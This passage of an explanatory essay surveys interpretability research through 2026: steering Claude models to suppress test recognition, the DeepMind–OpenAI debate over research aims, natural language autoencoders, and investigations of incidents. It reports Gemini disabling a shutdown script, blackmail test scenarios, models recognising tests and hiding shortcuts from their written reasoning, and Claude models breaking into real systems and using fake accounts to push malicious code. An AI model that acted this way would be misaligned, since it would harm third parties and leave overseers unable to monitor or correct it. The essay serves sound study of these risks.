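| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models but not all of it, though people often retell the case as if it explained everything. The first row is consistent with that retelling, since the most effective vector brought back most of the misbehaviour seen in Sonnet 4. But the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect. If every vector really caused misbehaviour in 4% of scenarios, the highest measured rate would typically be about 7%. On the sabotage test,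 steering brought back very little misbehaviour. Test recognition could still explain more of the improvement than these figures suggest, because a model that no longer mentions a test may still recognise it.

The reason the steering worked is also uncertain. In the scenario about company secrets, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. With a vector subtracted, it deleted them without discussing whether it should. The unsteered model may have silently recognised the test, or the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. A vector could also combine recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, though the texts used to make the vectors didn't mention right or wrong. Anthropic found no sign of deliberate deception by the model, and suspected that recognising a test simply made its principles more salient.

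For a company deciding whether to trust its tests, how much the model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior matters more than the mechanism behind the change. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which had also tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception. Steering gave Anthropic a rough idea of the size of this effect, which more tests of the same kind could not have done. It didn't show how the model behaves in real use, since nobody uses the steered version.

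### Measurable payoff or complete understanding?

In December 2025, Nanda (2025) used Sonnet 4.5 as an example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which discussed what interpretability researchers should aim for and explained why the DeepMind team he led had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and picks a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that should become easier if the research is working. It tries the simplest methods first, and subtracting two sets of activations is one of the simplest white-box methods.

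The team's own experience was one of its best arguments. It had spent much of 2024 building sparse autoencoders that reconstructed activations more accurately from few features. The error fell, but nobody knew what new uses this made possible. Comparing the autoencoders with ordinary probes was much more informative.

The team investigated another case without needing to examine the model's internals. While working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Other researchers found that some coding models occasionally resisted even with that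 instruction, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

Nanda's team also thought very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, while complete reverse-engineering was still far off. They thought partial understanding could already prevent some harm.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared complete understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program as it runs instead of printing a few values, guessing what is wrong and trying again. Programmers who use one often discover that they had been making false assumptions they would never have thought to test. Gao also argued that future AI will probably be very different from today's, and that people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

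Gao thinks ambitious research can be measured too. Researchers can remove everything outside the circuit they think performs a task and see whether the model still performs it. The 2022 circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John" included more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words, and each head had 64 channels. Gao reports that OpenAI can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI trained new models with few connections instead of explaining an existing one. On the strictest tests Gao's team could devise, every existing method scores zero. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also shows how far away complete understanding is.

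One reader replied that the goal is probably impossible. To be certain of any answer about a model, you would have to account for the whole model to show that nothing elsewhere in it undermines the answer. This is especially hard because other components can compensate when researchers remove one. If Gao would settle for more reliable answers, the reader saw little difference between that and what DeepMind was proposing.

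Another reader gave a stronger reason to keep the ambitious aim. Training a model against a warning sign may only teach it to hide the sign, as Nanda had warned in 2022, and this limits how useful probes and steering vectors can be. Developers who understand what went wrong have a better chance of correcting the cause.

Other critics thought that DeepMind's approach would crowd out understanding, even if nobody intended it to. Methods that use a model's internals take more effort than prompting, so if researchers have to beat prompting on a chosen task to justify their work, they will drop projects that teach them a lot about a model but don't improve the score. One critic gave natural language autoencoders as an example of the methods researchers would keep. These autoencoders help agents find planted faults, but nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words, and the model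 writing the description may add things that the activation doesn't contain. Another critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for.

Nanda's team answered that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher can form a theory of how a model works, predict the effect of changing part of it, and check. Olah had said nearly the same about circuits in 2020. The team agreed that undirected curiosity might produce bigger breakthroughs and wanted some of it to continue, but suspected that researchers already did more than enough because they enjoyed it. It advised them to explore for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether they had found anything real. Two weeks is very short for the kind of science the critics had in mind, though the team allowed extensions, and longer periods in slower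 areas.

Gao's programme has the opposite problem. One of its goals is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model OpenAI released in 2018, but Gao accepts that the current method can't be scaled up to the leading models. Gao hopes that what researchers learn from small models will show them how to understand larger ones. One supporter thought researchers could still come to understand the larger models in time if AI systems did much of the work.

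## 2026: interpretability in release decisions and incident investigations

Natural language autoencoders, the tool that helped AI agents find a planted fault without the training data, turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Before Anthropic published the method in May 2026, it had already used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview ahead of their deployment.

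### From numbers to words and back

Nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train such a tool on, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on whether an activation could be recovered from its description. They made three copies of the model under study. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and the third, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the same information.

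Each round of training works like this:

1. Run some ordinary text through the unchanged copy and record the activations at one word, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
2. Put those numbers into the verbaliser in place of a word, and have it write a description of up to about 500 word-pieces.
3. Give the reconstructor only the description and have it produce an activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor's weights to reduce the error, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to small errors.

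The researchers score the match by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

h is the original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and m is the average of all the activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. Suppose h is (3, 1), m is (1, 1) and the reconstructor produces ĥ = (2, 1.4). The squared error is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16, while guessing the average gives an error of 4, so the score for this activation is 1 − 1.16/4 = 0.71. Anthropic's finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

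When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. So they had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise text snippets, and first trained both copies on the summaries. That alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In later training, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point helped keep the descriptions readable.

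### What turned up in Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. It seemed to treat small, irrelevant cues as signs that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

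This is the most convincing of the cases, because the faulty data are evidence that anyone can check without trusting the descriptions.

In another case, which concerned honesty, a user asked the model to calculate a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own figure. They mentioned deception only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. The researchers checked part of this with another method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool returned anything, and it outweighed the feature for "ends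 in 92".

The descriptions also suggested that the model recognised tests more often than it mentioned. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description from that run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

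Anthropic found signs of such awareness in 16% of runs of a test that gives the model a chance to act destructively while coding, although the model did not mention a test in any of them. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

To get these figures, the researchers took 50 random word-pieces from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Such a rule can magnify small error rates. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag

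1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of transcripts. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the error rate on ordinary text is well below that. It could be higher on exam questions, though. The verbaliser is itself a copy of Claude, and might infer from an activation that the text looks like an exam even if the model under study had drawn no such conclusion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by making changes that should affect how likely the model was to suspect a test. Steering the model towards recognising tests raised the score, and steering it away lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the score or left it unchanged on all eleven tests they tried. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but it can't show how strongly the model suspected a test. On the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the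 50 samples often missed the relevant sentence.

### The auditing game again

The researchers also returned to the model with the planted objective of exploiting a reward model's biases. An AI agent had to find out why the model had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the underlying cause in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, including the chocolate one, but not the objective that connected them.

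A developer could run the agent many times. If each attempt has a 12–15% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 72–80% chance of producing at least one success. But eight or nine of the ten reports will usually be wrong, and the developer will have to work out which to believe.

The researchers took activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that an auditor of a new model would lack. Descriptions of activations from a later layer often mentioned the individual biases but never the general aim.

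Among agents that could search the training data, those with only the first stage, which contained the planted documents, did better than those with all the stages. Those with all the data assumed that the fault had come from the later stages and mostly looked there.

### Can anyone trust the descriptions?

The training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and that more training didn't reduce the rate. The descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about names or quotations. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about the model's suspicions or intentions.

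The starting summaries make this worse. The researchers produced them by asking Opus 4.5 what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", a prompt they admit "leads the witness". The verbaliser might therefore have learned to write plausible accounts of a language model's thinking, and such an account of a model in a blackmail scenario might well mention a test.

In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) object more generally that interpretability treats abstractions and statistical artefacts as real things. Their objection would clearly cover a method that produces sentences about a model's suspicions.

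The best answer to both objections comes from editing the descriptions. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's standing instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect.

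The edited text didn't mention which number to choose, so the description had captured something that influenced the model's decision. However, this is only one artificial case, and the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt. The researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model. In a similar experiment with a rhyming poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description worked about half the time.

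The reconstructions got only slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. This is evidence against another possible problem, that the two copies had developed a private code that gave the words a different meaning for the reconstructor.

The amount of computation required is a more practical problem. The verbaliser writes about 500 word-pieces for each activation, so describing every word-piece in a transcript of 10,000 word-pieces would produce five million. Developers can use the method to investigate a few suspicious conversations but not to monitor everything a model does.

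### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Reading the chain of thought takes much less work, and Segerie had expected it to expose the first AI able to plan a catastrophe. Developers have since reported that this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

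The argument for monitoring written reasoning was that a model would need to write out its reasoning to solve anything difficult. Each gain in silent problem-solving weakens that argument, though a model that can solve a problem silently isn't necessarily hiding anything.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts. The penalty accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts openly but took more of them without mentioning them. Anyone relying on the chain of thought would have concluded that its behaviour had improved.

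Developers can avoid Google's mistake by following Google's own policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. They may find it harder to stop models from getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, since that ability may come with being more capable. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to read activations than they had in 2023, when Segerie recommended reading the chain of thought instead, but the methods for reading activations are no more accurate as a result.

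### Investigating the break-ins

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic found the first three cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, including a fourth break-in, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic found this case in August, then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

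All of this was a search of what the models had written and done. Natural language autoencoders couldn't have replaced that search. Even if the transcripts averaged only 1,000 tokens, describing every activation would require generating about 240 trillion tokens. Anthropic had used these autoencoders in its audit of Opus 4.6, but they didn't lead it to the January break-in. They can only describe transcripts that someone chooses to give them.

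White-box methods are more useful once investigators have the transcript and want to know why the model acted as it did. If a model believed its surroundings were simulated, the main fault lay with the people who had connected it to the internet, but the model was at fault if it had noticed signs that the systems were real and carried on. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into them.

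Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to conceal what they did. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published before it had finished its analysis, had blamed poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both of the models' faults in earlier system cards, but it lacked an alarm that would go off when those faults led to a real break-in.

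The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in August. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

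Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. More runs would narrow that range but wouldn't explain why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the Institute disagree over whether the cause was better training or the newer models knowing they were being tested. Anthropic had faced the same question with Sonnet 4.5 and got a rough answer by suppressing the model's recognition of tests. Researchers could compare these models with that recognition suppressed, though a change in behaviour might still come from damage to the model's reasoning.

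In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the outside evaluator METR investigated. Investigators can use logs and messages to establish what agents did, without access to activations. Activations would be more useful for finding out why the agents did it, since an agent's written reasons may not be its real ones.

### Anthropic changes course

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had changed its priorities. Lindsey explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Its main tasks now are detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also studies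 how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations.

The team's reasons include the decline of readable reasoning and the need to investigate incidents like the break-ins. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. That team was responding more to the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders, while Lindsey stresses that developers now need interpretability much more urgently.

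Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic wanted interpretability to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The change of priorities is compatible with that goal, because good detection doesn't require complete understanding, and a team that works on detection may well reach the goal sooner. Still, the goal looks ambitious with less than a month of 2026 left. In May, the company's best new tool found the cause of one planted fault in about one in seven attempts.

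The goal was also narrower than the original hope. Olah had wanted a complete list of a model's features, so that researchers could show the model would never deliberately lie. Work that pays off within 18 months is unlikely to produce anything like that.

### Were neurons readable all along?

In the same few weeks, other researchers argued that full understanding might be easier than people had thought. The field had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on those early studies and is now at the start-up Goodfire, thinks they misread the evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that design faults in the early image classifier made its later layers hard to read. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but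 99–100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the network's size or training data.

Two studies of language models support part of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will activate. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support, but a separate project at Anthropic came to similar conclusions two weeks later.

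Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's computation. Each neuron they studied has a fixed list of output numbers. When the neuron activates, the network multiplies this list by the activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. If the list is (0.2, −0.1) and the activation is 3, the neuron adds (0.6, −0.3).

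To interpret such a list, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a middle layer affects the model's output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by leaving out groups of positions that give poor results.

One neuron in a Llama model was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, and in both cases it was adding "John". Anyone who looked only at those texts would conclude that the neuron had two unrelated meanings. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They name BERT's shifting neurons among the findings that had turned researchers away from interpreting individual neurons. Many of those puzzles may disappear if researchers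 judge neurons by what they add.

It is less clear how useful this is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons that should respond to harmful text, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes had similar results. For steering, though, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

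Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for this appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem because the model would pass the check, but someone who found a way round the block could get the knowledge back. This is a practical use for looking inside a model, and it doesn't depend on settling whether the model has hidden aims.

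### Should developers train on what they find?

Goodfire has promoted using interpretability to shape how models learn, as well as to inspect them afterwards. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

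Ordinary training rewards outputs, so it can't distinguish a model that is honest from one that only looks honest. A signal from inside the model might, which makes it attractive to train on. But a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it, a danger Nanda described in 2022. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* applies this concern to natural language autoencoders and warns that if developers reward a model for activations that produce innocent descriptions, the descriptions will become less useful for audits. Google's accident is the closest thing to a test so far. It involved written reasoning rather than activations, but the penalty made that reasoning look better than the model's behaviour.

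Both sides can have a point. Suppose a model has 100 deceptive habits and a probe can detect 80 of them. Developers train against the probe, which removes 60 of those 80 but changes the other 20 so that the probe no longer detects them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive habits | 100 | 40 |
| Habits the probe detects | 80 | 0 |

The model is now less deceptive, which is what supporters of the idea want. But the probe now detects no deception, so the developers have lost their means of finding the 40 habits that remain. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad those 40 are, which the probe can no longer help them judge. Developers could keep a second detector that they never use in training, but it would help only if it could still detect the habits that the first one misses.

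The Russian replies suggest a safer way to use the same information. The researchers used the descriptions to find faulty training examples, which developers can then correct. Correcting the data doesn't reward the model for how its activations look, so it doesn't directly train the model to disguise them. This works only when the fault comes from data that someone can find.

### What governments ask for

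In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which noted that experts often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that this makes it hard to use advanced AI where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme, led by DARPA, on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control and making them harder to attack. DARPA's earlier programme on explainable AI was meant to help users decide when to trust a system, while the new plan focused more on whether anyone can predict what the system will do.

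The Pope also called for more interpretability research in an encyclical of May 2026, arguing that people need to know how AI works before they can judge it morally. Weatherby and colleagues note this with some irritation.

Laws on the most powerful models require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Behavioural tests are enough to meet all these requirements. Amodei argued in 2025 that it was too early to require scans of models' internals, and none of these laws requires them.

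The EU's rule does require evaluations to reflect the state of the art, so it could come to cover white-box methods if they become standard practice. California's law may create a need for them sooner. It requires developers to report, among other incidents, cases where a model uses deceptive techniques to get around the company's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When a coding agent switches off a monitor and then denies it, the company has to decide whether the agent was deceiving it or had made a mistake, and the agent's own account won't help much.
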